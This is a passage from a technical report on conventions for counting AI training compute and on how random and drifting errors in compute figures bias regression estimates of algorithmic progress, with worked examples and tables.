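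Even with the right parameter count, estimates of the whole run's compute differ. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the model's dimensions, and gives DeepSeek's reported usage as 2.8 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at the speeds above throughout, those hours come to 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the mask or 4.4 × 10²⁴ without it. The highest of these estimates is 1.5 times the lowest, even though this is one of the better-documented recent models.

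### The backward pass

The backward pass usually takes twice as many FLOP as the forward pass because each layer requires two matrix multiplications instead of one. The first computes the error signal passed back to the previous layer, and the second computes the gradient for the layer's own parameters.

Epoch AI gives this 2:1 ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass FLOP only for dense models that are not recurrent. A dense model uses all its parameters for every input, and a recurrent one reads a text step by step and feeds its own output back in, as many language models did before the transformer. The ratio also doesn't hold when developers fine-tune a model but freeze most of its parameters. Frozen layers don't need the multiplication that computes gradients for their parameters, so the ratio falls to about 1:1 and the total to about 4ND. For a run with GPT-3's parameters and tokens, that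 would be 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 3.15 × 10²³.

Timing the forward and backward passes is a poor way to check the ratio of their FLOP. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), the forward pass through one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model took 7.7 milliseconds and the backward pass took 11.9. The backward pass took only about 1.5 times as long, even though it does about twice as many operations.

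### Recomputed activations

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and recompute them during the backward pass. Full recomputation adds a second forward pass, which raises the total from 6ND to 8ND, or by a third.

*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) uses the higher count. It estimates that training GPT-3 on 1,024 NVIDIA A100 chips, each running at 140 trillion FLOP per second, would take 34 days. Multiplying these figures gives 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 3.15 × 10²³ from 6ND.

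*Reducing Activation Recomputation* distinguishes model FLOP, the operations in one forward and one backward pass, from hardware FLOP, which are all the operations the chips perform. The paper also proposes recomputing only part of the attention calculation, which adds just 2.7% more FLOP for GPT-3 and 1.6% for MT-NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters. The gap between the two counts should therefore be largest for big models trained before such methods spread.

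Utilization figures have the same ambiguity, because papers don't always specify whether they report model FLOP utilization or hardware FLOP utilization. Multiplying chip-time by peak FLOP/s and model FLOP utilization gives model FLOP, which is comparable with 6ND. Using hardware FLOP utilization instead gives the larger total.

### Low-precision operations

Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes a chip much less work than multiplying two 32-bit numbers, but the usual convention counts each multiplication as one FLOP. Epoch AI does not adjust for precision, and for some older models it records integer operations in the same column as floating-point operations.

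Much of DeepSeek-V3's training arithmetic used 8-bit numbers. According to Zhao and colleagues, no earlier open-source large model was trained this way. At peak speed, chips of that generation do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so weighting the FLOP count by chip time could reduce it by up to half.

The hardware method carries a more practical risk of using the wrong peak. Zhao and colleagues report a utilization of 39% or 44%, depending on how they treat the causal mask, and both figures are relative to the 16-bit peak. Someone who knows that the model was trained in 8-bit might multiply either figure by the 8-bit peak, which would double the estimate.

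### Which stages count

Developers usually start by pretraining a modern language model on a large body of text. They then fine-tune it on selected examples and often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Epoch AI's main compute figure includes pretraining and the training of any existing base model that the developers built on. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. It treats training as fine-tuning if the developers call it that or if it is clearly a distinct phase that starts from a pretrained model. Reinforcement learning after pretraining seems to meet the second criterion.

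The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should calculate the total. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The methods are nearly the same as Epoch AI's, and developers can use 6ND for some large dense transformers. Operations count equally at any precision, and developers may leave out recomputed activations. Repeated data counts each time, so D is about 10 trillion tokens in one example where a model made 164 passes through 61 billion tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also counts every pass.

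The rule on which training stages to count is broader than Epoch AI's. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, developers should add up all the compute that contributed to its capabilities, including fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also counts, because it changes the model's parameters. For other models, only compute that contributes directly to changing the parameters counts.

The compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training data written by an AI model, counts unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Suppose a model with N parameters generates its own training data, keeps a tenth of it and trains on that once. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, and training on one takes about 6N. The model generates ten tokens for each one it keeps, so counting generation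 raises the compute per kept token from about 6N to 26N FLOP, or about 4.3 times as much.

The guidelines have a different rule for distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for example, has a section on distillation from DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model. Under the guidelines, V3's training compute would exclude the compute used to train R1 but include any compute used to generate private training data for V3 with R1.

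Developers can also leave out of their counts safety tests, the training of separate reward models, and experiments that were useful only for what staff learned from them. Companies rarely publish how much compute goes into failed or exploratory runs. In one research example, all the experiments by Porian and colleagues took 3.03 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 38 times as much as their largest single run. That ratio is probably far higher than for a commercial model, because their purpose was to compare hundreds of small runs.

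The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For a report of 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that allows a true value between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10²⁵. This is much stricter than Epoch AI's Confident label, which allows a factor of 3. Full recomputation alone would exceed the 30% margin. The guidelines have rules for recomputation and most of the other cases, but not for the causal mask.

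The guidelines seem to contain a mistake. They describe a dense transformer as large enough for 6ND if it has many more *parameters* than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its input, but the fraction *T*/(12*d*) shows that the relevant comparison is with the model's *width*. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the threshold is about 10,700. Practically every language model has many more parameters than that, but GPT-3's width of 12,288 is only slightly above it, so attention would add 87% at that length.

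### The Kaplan and Chinchilla discrepancy

A counting rule also contributed to a wrong answer about how developers should split additional compute between a larger model and more data.

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73. By that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues got an exponent of about 0.50, so model size and data should both grow by a factor of 3.2. They tested both rules at 10²¹ FLOP, and a model of 2.80 billion parameters, close to the size their own rule recommends, did better than one of 4.74 billion, close to the size Kaplan's rule recommends.

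The earlier result had already influenced the design of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' result implies that about 20 is optimal.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues because of the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had not matched that decline to the length of each run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a similar explanation, attributing the difference to runs that had not converged. Two studies from 2024 instead point to how parameters and FLOP were counted.

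Kaplan and colleagues had excluded the embedding parameters from both N and C. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, fitted a formula for the effect to the models in Hoffmann and colleagues' study:

$$N_{\text{total}} = N + 47{,}491 \times N^{1/3}$$

Here N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. When N is 1 million, the model has 5.7 million parameters in total, so Kaplan's count excludes 83% of them. When N is 1 billion, the total is 1.05 billion, and the count excludes only 5%. The total therefore grows by a factor of only about 180 as N grows by a factor of 1,000. Kaplan's count also treats the excluded parameters as if they required no compute, which changes which model looks best for a given compute budget.

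Pearce and Song then used Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula to simulate training runs for 20 models in the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied, and analysed the results with embeddings excluded. This raised the exponent from the formula's own 0.46 to 0.74, or from 0.51 to 0.78 with constants that Epoch AI had re-estimated. Both increases exceed the 0.23 gap between the published results, so in this simulation the counting rule and the small models explain the whole gap. For five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, the exponent was 0.49 with total parameters and 0.74 without embeddings.

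Porian and colleagues did the more thorough test, with over 900 training runs on two datasets. They started from a close copy of Kaplan's set-up and corrected one thing at a time:

| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 data | Exponent, RefinedWeb data |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's set-up | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
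| Training settings tuned for each model size | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Kaplan's warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, was so long that some small models should have finished training before it ended. Counting the output layer accounts for 48% of the total fall in the exponent on the first dataset and 38% on the second, although these shares could depend on the order of the corrections. Matching the decline of the learning rate to each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested, lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

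The two studies correct nearly the same omission. Porian and colleagues add the output layer, while Pearce and Song add the embedding table, which is usually a matrix of the same size. They attribute different shares of the gap to this omission, partly because they start from different exponents. Kaplan and colleagues obtained a raw exponent of 0.88, which became 0.73 after they adjusted for batch size. Porian and colleagues start from the raw figure, so part of the gap they explain is due to training settings that the adjusted figure already corrects for.

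But the starting point doesn't explain everything. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned settings but restored the old count and the long warm-up, they got 0.717, which suggests that the warm-up also contributes to the smaller gap. Pearce and Song's simulation has no warm-up, so it can't show this effect. Porian and colleagues also worked at roughly Kaplan's scale, with about a thousand times the compute of Pearce and Song's experiments. Their result is the better guide, and according to it, counting is the largest single cause but probably not the only one.

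The counting rule also affects the relationship between loss and compute, which estimates of algorithmic progress depend on. Pearce and Song compare Kaplan's exponent of 0.057 with the 0.155 implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. They get 0.066 from the same formula when they exclude embeddings, use small models and leave out E, the part of the loss that no model can remove.

Omitting attention from the FLOP count affected the exponents much less than omitting the output layer did. When Porian and colleagues included attention, their exponents hardly changed, because it adds a fairly similar percentage to the compute of all their models, and multiplying every compute figure by the same number leaves an exponent unchanged. The output layer had a larger effect because its share of the compute falls steeply as models grow.

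### Sizes of the conventions

The factors below are the larger total divided by the smaller one, for the same run unless the table states otherwise.

| Choice | Typical factor | Models or period most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add counted as two operations or one | 2 | Image classifiers and others whose papers report multiply-adds |
| Output layer counted or left out | 1.1 at 900 million parameters, 16 at 5 million | Small models, including those in scaling experiments |
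| Embedding table counted or left out | 1.004 for GPT-3, 1.4 for the original Transformer | Small models with large vocabularies |
| Masked attention counted or left out | 1.01 for GPT-3, 1.13 for DeepSeek-V3 | Narrow models and models trained on long texts |
| Attention counted in full or halved for the mask | 1.01 for GPT-3, 1.12 for DeepSeek-V3 | The same |
| Total or active parameters | 11 for DeepSeek-V2, 18 for DeepSeek-V3 | Mixture-of-experts models, mostly recent |
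| Backward pass at twice or once the forward pass | 1.5 | Fine-tuning with most parameters frozen |
| Full recomputation counted or left out | 1.33 | Large models, especially before about 2022 |
| 8-bit or 16-bit peak speed in the hardware method | 2 | Models trained in 8-bit, mostly since late 2024 |
| Synthetic data generation counted or left out | 4.3 for that data, if the developer keeps a tenth | Recent models trained on private synthetic data |
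| All experiments or only the largest run | 38 in the study by Porian and colleagues | Research projects; seldom published for commercial models |

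## Why random error in compute makes algorithmic progress look faster

In a joint regression, random errors in compute figures flatten the fitted relationship between performance and compute. This happens even in a table of several hundred models, where some figures are too high and others too low. Because newer models also use more compute, the flatter fit makes some of the improvement that compute caused show up as algorithmic progress.

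The argument assumes classical error, meaning that recorded log compute is true log compute plus an error unrelated to the model's true compute, date or performance. Some real errors vary with the model's date, however, and the error in a well-calibrated best guess is independent of the recorded value rather than the true one. This second kind, called Berkson error, affects the estimates differently.

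An error that multiplies every compute figure by the same factor does not bias estimates of algorithmic progress, because it changes only the constant in the regression. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) makes this point about counting only the final training run, which would not bias the paper's estimates if that run were a constant fraction of all the compute a project used. Errors that differ between models can bias the estimates.

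### The compute slope shrinks

A joint regression can separate the effect of compute from that of date only by comparing models of similar age. Let *s* now be the standard deviation of true log compute among such models, rather than the yearly rise in performance, and σ the standard deviation of the error.

With date held fixed, the least-squares slope is the covariance of recorded compute with performance, divided by the variance of recorded compute. The error adds σ² to the variance. It adds nothing to the covariance, because it is unrelated to performance. So the fitted slope is

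$$\hat{k} = \frac{k s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2} = \lambda k, \qquad \lambda = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where *k* is the true compute slope. The factor λ is the reliability ratio, the share of the variance in recorded log compute, among models of the same date, that is real.

Among models released in the same month, those with the highest recorded compute include a disproportionate number whose compute was overestimated. These overestimated models perform worse than their recorded compute would suggest. Those with the lowest recorded compute include a disproportionate number of models whose compute was underestimated, and these perform better than expected. Both effects flatten the line relating performance to recorded compute.

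Suppose that λ is 0.73 and that compute and errors are both lognormal. A model recorded at ten times the typical compute for its date then used, on average, 5.4 times that typical amount. If the true slope is 10 points per order of magnitude, its score is on average 7.3 points above the typical score instead of 10.

Statisticians call this attenuation and have known about it since Charles Spearman's 1904 work on correlations. Carroll and Ruppert (2002) derive the formula in their course notes on measurement error, and refer readers to Wayne Fuller's 1987 textbook, *Measurement Error Models*, for the linear theory. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) covers the same bias in models trained on noisy inputs. In the case it gives, the error is as large as the real spread, and the slope is half its true size.

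Carroll and Ruppert show that attenuation depends on how much compute varies after accounting for the other explanatory variables, so it is worse when compute and date are correlated. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* argues that minor errors in its data are likely to have little effect because training compute varies by many orders of magnitude. This would be right if the regression used all of that variation to estimate the slope, but much of it comes from the growth of compute over time. A joint regression can't use that part because it can't separate growth in compute from the passage of time.

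The difference can be large. For example, if models are spread evenly over ten years, compute grows 4.1-fold a year and *s* is one order of magnitude, then the standard deviation of true log compute across the whole table is about two orders of magnitude. Error with a standard deviation of 0.61 orders of magnitude, as implied by Epoch AI's Likely label, would make up only 8% of the total recorded variance, but 27% of the variance among models of the same date.

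### The date term absorbs the difference

The average recorded compute of each year's models still grows at the correct rate *g*, because errors do cancel in an average. Performance also rises at its correct rate, which is *kg* from compute plus *m* from algorithms. But the regression now multiplies the growth in compute by a slope that is too small. It accounts for only λ*kg* of the yearly rise, and everything else goes to the date term:

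$$\hat{m} = m + (1 - \lambda) k g$$

Carroll and Ruppert give the same expression for any exactly measured variable that is correlated with a badly measured one. Here the exactly measured variable is release date and the badly measured one is compute.

Dividing this inflated date term by the shrunken slope gives

$$\hat{a} = \frac{m + (1-\lambda)kg}{\lambda k} = \frac{a + g}{\lambda} - g$$

or, more simply,

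$$\hat{a} + g = \frac{a + g}{\lambda}$$

The growth rate of effective compute is *a* + *g*. Random error inflates this sum by a factor of 1/λ but doesn't affect *g*, so the whole excess goes into the estimate of *a*. That estimate is therefore too high by a factor of more than 1/λ, and the factor is especially large if compute has been growing much faster than algorithms have been improving.

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) derives an equivalent formula for a different problem. Using a simplified version of the statistical model that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to language models, Whitfill examines the bias that arises if developers with better algorithms systematically train on more or less data than other developers releasing models at the same time. If they use less, the fit overstates algorithmic progress. Random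 error in the recorded data has the same effect as this negative correlation, because overestimating a language model's data makes it look as if the model had a lot of data and poor algorithms. Substituting −σ² for the covariance in Whitfill's formula gives the result above.

Whitfill also compares two estimates of the exponent relating loss to data. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed give about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got about 0.04 from their table of past models. As a first pass, Whitfill suggests that the estimate of algorithmic progress could be too high by a factor of about nine. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their table. Measurement error is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because errors would shrink a slope to a ninth of its true size only if their standard deviation were nearly three times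 the real spread in dataset size among models of the same date.

### How large the effect is

The following illustration assumes that the compute needed for a given performance actually falls by a factor of 3 each year, so it halves every 7.6 months. Physical compute grows 4.1× a year, the rate that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites for notable models. Effective compute therefore grows 12.3× a year. The spread *s* is one order of magnitude, and every compute figure in the table has a classical error of the same typical size.

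| Error in each compute figure | σ, orders of magnitude | λ | Fitted rate | Fitted halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 3.0× a year | 7.6 months |
| Random factor between ½ and 2 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 3.2× a year | 7.1 months |
| Confident | 0.29 | 0.92 | 3.7× a year | 6.4 months |
| Likely | 0.61 | 0.73 | 7.6× a year | 4.1 months |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 0.55 | 24× a year | 2.6 months |

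In the Likely row, *a* is 0.477 and *g* is 0.613 orders of magnitude, which sum to 1.090. Dividing the sum by 0.73 gives 1.493, and subtracting *g* leaves 0.880, a factor of 7.6.

Tables of training compute mix good and bad figures, and the bias depends on the average error variance. Taken literally, the July 2024 labels implied an overall standard deviation of 0.54 orders of magnitude, which would make true progress of 3× a year look like 6.2×. Without the 36 models labelled Speculative, it would look like 4.8×. Both results are probably too high, because many compute figures are more accurate than their labels imply. Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their figures to be accurate to within a factor of about two. If nearly all the figures in a table were that accurate, the bias would be small, but a minority of much larger errors could make it substantial.

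The bias depends as much on the spread of true compute as on the size of the errors. Researchers often restrict a sample to frontier models, which vary less in compute than models in general. If *s* is 0.5 orders of magnitude instead of 1, Confident-level error alone raises the estimate from 3× to 7× a year and shortens the halving time to 4.3 months. Likely-level error raises the estimate to about 120× a year, which is implausible.

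The trends that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to training compute give a rough idea of realistic spreads in compute. For each group of models, the researchers report a growth rate and the share of the variance in log compute that the trend explains. If the release dates were spaced evenly from 2016 to 2022, those figures imply that recorded compute varied around its trend by about 1.3 orders of magnitude for all 79 models, but by only about 0.4 for the 19 large-scale ones. The spread is smaller for the large-scale models partly because Sevilla and colleagues selected them for being unusually large for their date.

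Those spreads include the errors, so they limit how large classical errors can be. The large-scale models can't have had errors with a standard deviation of 0.61, because recorded compute would then have varied more than it did. Errors at the Confident level are possible, but true compute would then have a spread of only 0.3 orders of magnitude. So *s* = 0.5 is not an extreme assumption for a sample of frontier models.

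### Finding progress where there is none

The formula implies that random error in compute produces apparent algorithmic progress even when *a* is zero, meaning that algorithms did not improve and all gains came from compute. If *s* is one order of magnitude and compute grows 4.1-fold a year, Likely-level error produces an apparent improvement of 1.7× a year. Speculative-level error produces 3.2× a year, a halving time of about seven months, which is close to many published estimates.

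A statistically significant date term in a joint regression is therefore weak evidence of algorithmic progress unless the compute figures are accurate. The published estimates are not necessarily artefacts, because controlled experiments find real gains from better algorithms and few tables consist entirely of Speculative figures.

Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, measured how often this kind of false finding occurs. They simulated 75 million datasets in which one variable affected the outcome and a second did not, then tested the second variable at the usual 5% significance level. In one set of simulations, both variables had a reliability of 0.90, the first explained half the variance in the outcome, and the correlation between the two was 0.8. The test wrongly found an effect in 16% of datasets with 50 observations, 59% of those with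 250 and 99% of those with 1,000. When the variables were uncorrelated, the rate stayed at about 5%.

Brunner and Austin also describe a case from American education policy. Early analyses of Head Start, a programme for disadvantaged children, compared children in its short summer version with children who hadn't taken part. Those in the programme did worse on a test even after researchers controlled for socioeconomic status, so the programme seemed harmful. Critics pointed out that the researchers had measured socioeconomic status with error and so had only partly controlled for it. Later analyses that allowed for the error ruled out a harmful effect. In a joint regression, compute is the control variable, as socioeconomic status was for Head Start, and errors in recorded compute leave part of its effect in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

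Error in a control variable can bias the estimate of interest in either direction. Error in compute biases the estimate of algorithmic progress upward, because both compute and performance have risen over time. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists the belief that measurement error always leads to underestimation as one of five myths in epidemiology.

### Turning the regression around

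A regression on the same data can instead treat compute as the outcome and performance and date as the explanatory variables. The coefficient on date then directly measures how much recorded compute falls each year among models with the same score. Random errors in recorded compute add scatter but don't bias this coefficient, because positive and negative errors average out.

The weakness moves to the performance measure. Let τ² be the variance of performance among models with the same date and true compute. Some of it comes from imprecise benchmarks, and some comes from real differences in quality, since developers releasing models in the same month don't all have equally good algorithms. The share of the variance in performance at a given date that compute explains is

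$$\rho = \frac{k^2 s^2}{k^2 s^2 + \tau^2}$$

and the reverse regression gives

$$\hat{a}_{\text{reverse}} + g = \rho\,(a + g)$$

Noise in performance therefore lowers the estimate of *a* + *g*, whereas noise in compute raises it in the ordinary regression. If the two kinds of noise are independent, the true value lies between the two estimates, which are called the Gini–Frisch bounds. *Restricting Regression Slopes in the Errors-in-Variables Model by Bounding the Error Correlation* (Erickson, 1993) traces the basic result to Corrado Gini's 1921 work.

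If the true slope in the illustration is 10 points per order of magnitude, *s* is 1 and performance noise is 5 points, then ρ is 0.8 and the reverse regression gives 1.8× a year, a halving time of 14 months. With Likely-level error in the compute figures, the ordinary regression gives 7.6×. The range from 1.8× to 7.6× contains the true value of 3× but is too wide to be much help in estimating how fast algorithms improve. With Confident-level error, the range is 1.8× to 3.7×, which is more useful.

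More noise in performance can make the lower bound absurd. With 10 points of noise, ρ is 0.5, and the reverse regression implies that the compute needed for a given score *rises* by 17% a year.

Erickson notes that researchers rarely use the bounds because they are often too wide. The bounds on the effect of an exactly measured variable can be much narrower than the bounds on the effect of a badly measured one, but only when the two variables are nearly unrelated. Release date and compute are closely related, so this exception doesn't apply to estimates of algorithmic progress.

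The bounds also depend on the assumption that errors in compute are independent of the noise in performance. If the correlation between the two could take any value, no bounds exist. Erickson shows that the usual bounds still hold when the correlation is negative. They widen when it is positive, and they disappear once it could be as high as the correlation between performance and recorded compute among models of the same date, which is 0.76 in the Likely-level illustration.

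Estimating a model's compute from its benchmark scores would create a positive correlation, because the estimate would be too high for a model that did unusually well for its true compute. This is another reason to keep such estimates out of the regression.

The problem gets harder when a study enters parameters and data separately, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues do, because both contain errors. Leamer and Klepper (1984), in *Consistent Sets of Estimates for Regressions with Errors in All Variables*, analyzed linear regressions in which every variable has an error. They fit the regression once with each variable as the outcome, then rearrange the fitted equations to have the same outcome variable. If every coefficient has the same sign in all of the fits, the true coefficients lie within the range that the fits span, but otherwise the data alone set no limits on them.

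Their result requires the errors in different variables to be unrelated. The errors are related if an annotator calculates the number of tokens by dividing a compute estimate by six times the number of parameters, because overestimating the parameters then leads to underestimating the tokens.

### The other two designs

A fixed-capability comparison is close to a reverse regression because it measures how the compute of models with the same score changes over time. If it uses all models that reach the chosen score, random errors in compute add only scatter, while noise in the scores biases the estimated rate downward in the same way as above. A comparison that uses only the model that reached the score with the lowest recorded compute each year favours models with underestimated compute. This bias grows with the number of models to choose from.

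A two-step fit has the same weakness as the joint regression, but the errors that matter are those in the one family of models used to estimate the slope. The relevant λ depends on the size of these errors relative to the spread of compute within that family. Any error in the slope then carries over to the time trend, just as it does in the joint regression.

The three sizes of Llama 3 in Epoch AI's test of its benchmark method have a spread of about 0.7 orders of magnitude in training compute, and Meta published their parameter and token counts. If the compute figures calculated from those counts were accurate to about 10%, λ would be above 0.99. Errors in compute would then bias the estimated slope less, but the estimate would be more uncertain because it comes from very few models.

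The results of Ho, Denain and colleagues fit this pattern, with about 20× a year from the joint regression and 6× from the two-step fit. If the true rate were 6× and compute grew 4.1× a year, Likely-level errors with *s* at one order of magnitude would make a joint regression give just under 20×. But the agreement may be a coincidence, because the two designs use the data differently and could disagree even with perfect compute figures.

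### Why more data doesn't help

Adding models to the table makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The ratio λ depends on the typical size of the errors and the spread of true compute, and neither changes when the table gets longer. Van Smeden and colleagues point out that a larger sample can make up for the precision lost to measurement error, although it may need to be 50 times larger or more when the measurements are poor.

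In the Likely-level illustration with 5 points of performance noise, the true slope is 10 and the fitted slope is 7.3 on average. The 95% interval for the slope would typically run from about 6.1 to 8.5 with 100 models, and from 7.2 to 7.4 with 10,000. Both intervals exclude the true slope, and the larger sample would make a reader much more confident in the wrong answer.

A bootstrap has the same problem. It estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the rows of the table, with some rows repeated and others left out, and refitting the regression to each sample. Each row keeps the error in its recorded compute, so the new samples have about the same λ as the original and the estimates cluster around the biased value. The interval shows how much the estimate would change with a different selection of models, but not how much it would change with correct compute figures.

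More accurate compute figures would reduce the bias, and so would a sample in which models of the same age vary more in compute. Researchers who know roughly how large the errors are can also correct for them.

### Trends in compute itself

Random error in compute has much less effect on estimates of how fast training compute grows. These estimates come from regressing log compute on the date alone, and the date is known almost exactly. The errors scatter the points more widely around the fitted line but don't change its slope on average.

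Sevilla and colleagues tested this for their own estimates. They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples and, in each, multiplied every compute figure by a random factor drawn from a log-uniform distribution between ½ and 2. For the 98 models from 2010 to 2022, the median doubling time was 5.6 months, the same as in their main fit, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months.

The paper doesn't give an interval without the random factors, so its results don't isolate how much of the width comes from errors in compute, but it must be very little. If the release dates were evenly spaced, the variance of log compute around the trend was about 2.1 in squared orders of magnitude, and the random factors add only 0.03, which would widen the interval by less than 1%. The choice of models mattered far more. For large-scale models from 2016 to 2022, the doubling time was 10.7 months.

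The test covers only errors that are independent from one model to the next. For example, if the figures for recent models were systematically too high, the measured growth would be too fast, and random factors centred on 1 would not reveal it.

Using the same test on a joint regression would give misleading results. The compute figures already contain errors, and the random factors add a second set, so the slope shrinks further. In the example where Confident-level error turns a true rate of 3× a year into 3.7×, perturbing every figure again by the same typical amount would centre the bootstrap estimates on about 4.6×. A researcher who did this to allow for uncertainty in compute would get a wider interval, centred further from the truth than the original estimate.

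## Errors that follow date, architecture or performance

Many errors in compute figures aren't classical, because they depend on a model's date, design or performance. Mixture-of-experts models are mostly recent, so mistakes in counting their parameters are too. Some compute estimates start from a model's benchmark scores, so their errors can depend on its performance. Errors like these can bias a fitted trend in either direction, though one kind doesn't bias a joint regression.

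### Drift

An error that multiplies every figure by the same factor, such as 2, leaves the estimated rate unchanged, but one whose factor grows or shrinks over time does not. Let *d* be the yearly change in the average error in log compute, which is positive if recorded compute rises relative to true compute. Recorded compute then grows by *g* + *d* a year instead of *g*. The fitted slope doesn't change, because models of the same date have the same average error. Performance still rises by *k*(*a* + *g*) a year, so with a fitted slope of λ*k* the estimate is

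$$\hat{a} = \frac{k(a+g)}{\lambda k} - (g + d) = \frac{a+g}{\lambda} - g - d$$

Drift therefore changes the measured growth of compute and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress by equal and opposite amounts, so the estimated growth of effective compute stays the same.

The other two designs also compare recorded compute across dates, so a drift of *d* lowers their estimates of *a* by *d* too.

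A change of counting convention has a similar effect. As an illustration, suppose that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 3 a year, that there is no random error (λ = 1), and that release dates are evenly spaced. Halfway through the sample, annotators adopt a rule that doubles or halves every new figure, and nobody converts the old ones. A straight line fitted to this jump has a slope of 1.5 × ln 2 / *T* a year, where *T* is the length of the sample in years:

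| Length of sample | Later figures doubled | No change | Later figures halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 2.6× a year (8.6 months) | 3× a year (7.6 months) | 3.4× a year (6.8 months) |
| 2 years | 1.8× a year (14.4 months) | 3× a year (7.6 months) | 5.0× a year (5.1 months) |

Differences in counting conventions typically change a compute estimate by about a factor of two. This has little effect on an annual rate of progress measured over eight years, but a larger one over the two or three years that many studies of recent language models cover. For two models released a month apart, like Grok 4 and GPT-5, a twofold error in one model's compute would change the annualized rate by a factor of 2¹², or about 4,000.

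### Compute missing from recent totals

The most important drift at present probably comes from compute that recent totals leave out. Epoch AI's main compute figure, for example, seems to exclude reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining. If developers spend a growing share of compute on RL, recorded compute falls increasingly short of true compute. That makes *d* negative, so the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high.

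In early 2025, omitting RL compute still caused only a small error. DeepSeek-R1, released that January, is the best-documented case, but estimates of its RL compute disagree. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts its RL stage at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of the pretraining compute of its base model, DeepSeek-V3. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining, for R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained with RL alone.

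R1 went through more stages than R1-Zero, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Chips run further below their peak speed in RL than in pretraining, because much of the work is generating answers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilization of 5–20% for RL, although its appendix uses 1–10%. Even at 20% utilization, 6 × 10²³ FLOP would take about 840,000 hours on the chips that DeepSeek used, more than eight times the figure for R1-Zero. The estimate that RL used 20% as much compute as pretraining is therefore probably too high. If the omitted compute did grow from nothing to 20% of pretraining compute over two years, a true rate of 3× a year would look like 3.3×.

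The omission has grown quickly since. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that OpenAI says it trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, which it had released four months earlier. OpenAI gave no absolute numbers. If the two models used similar amounts of pretraining compute, o3's RL stage would have taken 40% of that amount if o1's took 4%, and 200% if o1's took 20%.

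For at least one newer model, most of the compute came after pretraining. The coding company Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from another developer. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the compute went into additional training and RL. A dataset entry that counted only the base model's compute would be too low by a factor of 6.7.

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows company-wide figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis for the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, the share for pretraining falls from 67% to 7%, while the share for RL and other post-training rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for later quarters are estimates.

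If these shares also held for each released model and a table recorded only pretraining, the recorded figures would be too low by a factor of 1.07 at the start and 8.9 at the end. At a constant rate over those 2.75 years, this error would grow 2.2× a year and make true progress of 3× a year look like 6.5×.

This is close to a worst case. Company-wide shares include experiments and unreleased models. If the shares measure chip time, they also overstate the FLOP that went into RL. The apparent rate would be about 5× with utilization of 10% for RL and 23% for pretraining, which are near the middle of the ranges in Denain and Wu's main text. Nobody can calculate the real drift because, as Epoch AI points out, there isn't enough public data on post-training compute to fit a trend.

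Omitting RL compute biases a study that compares pretraining compute with benchmark scores, because RL improves those scores. A study that uses pretraining loss as its outcome should leave RL compute out, because pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

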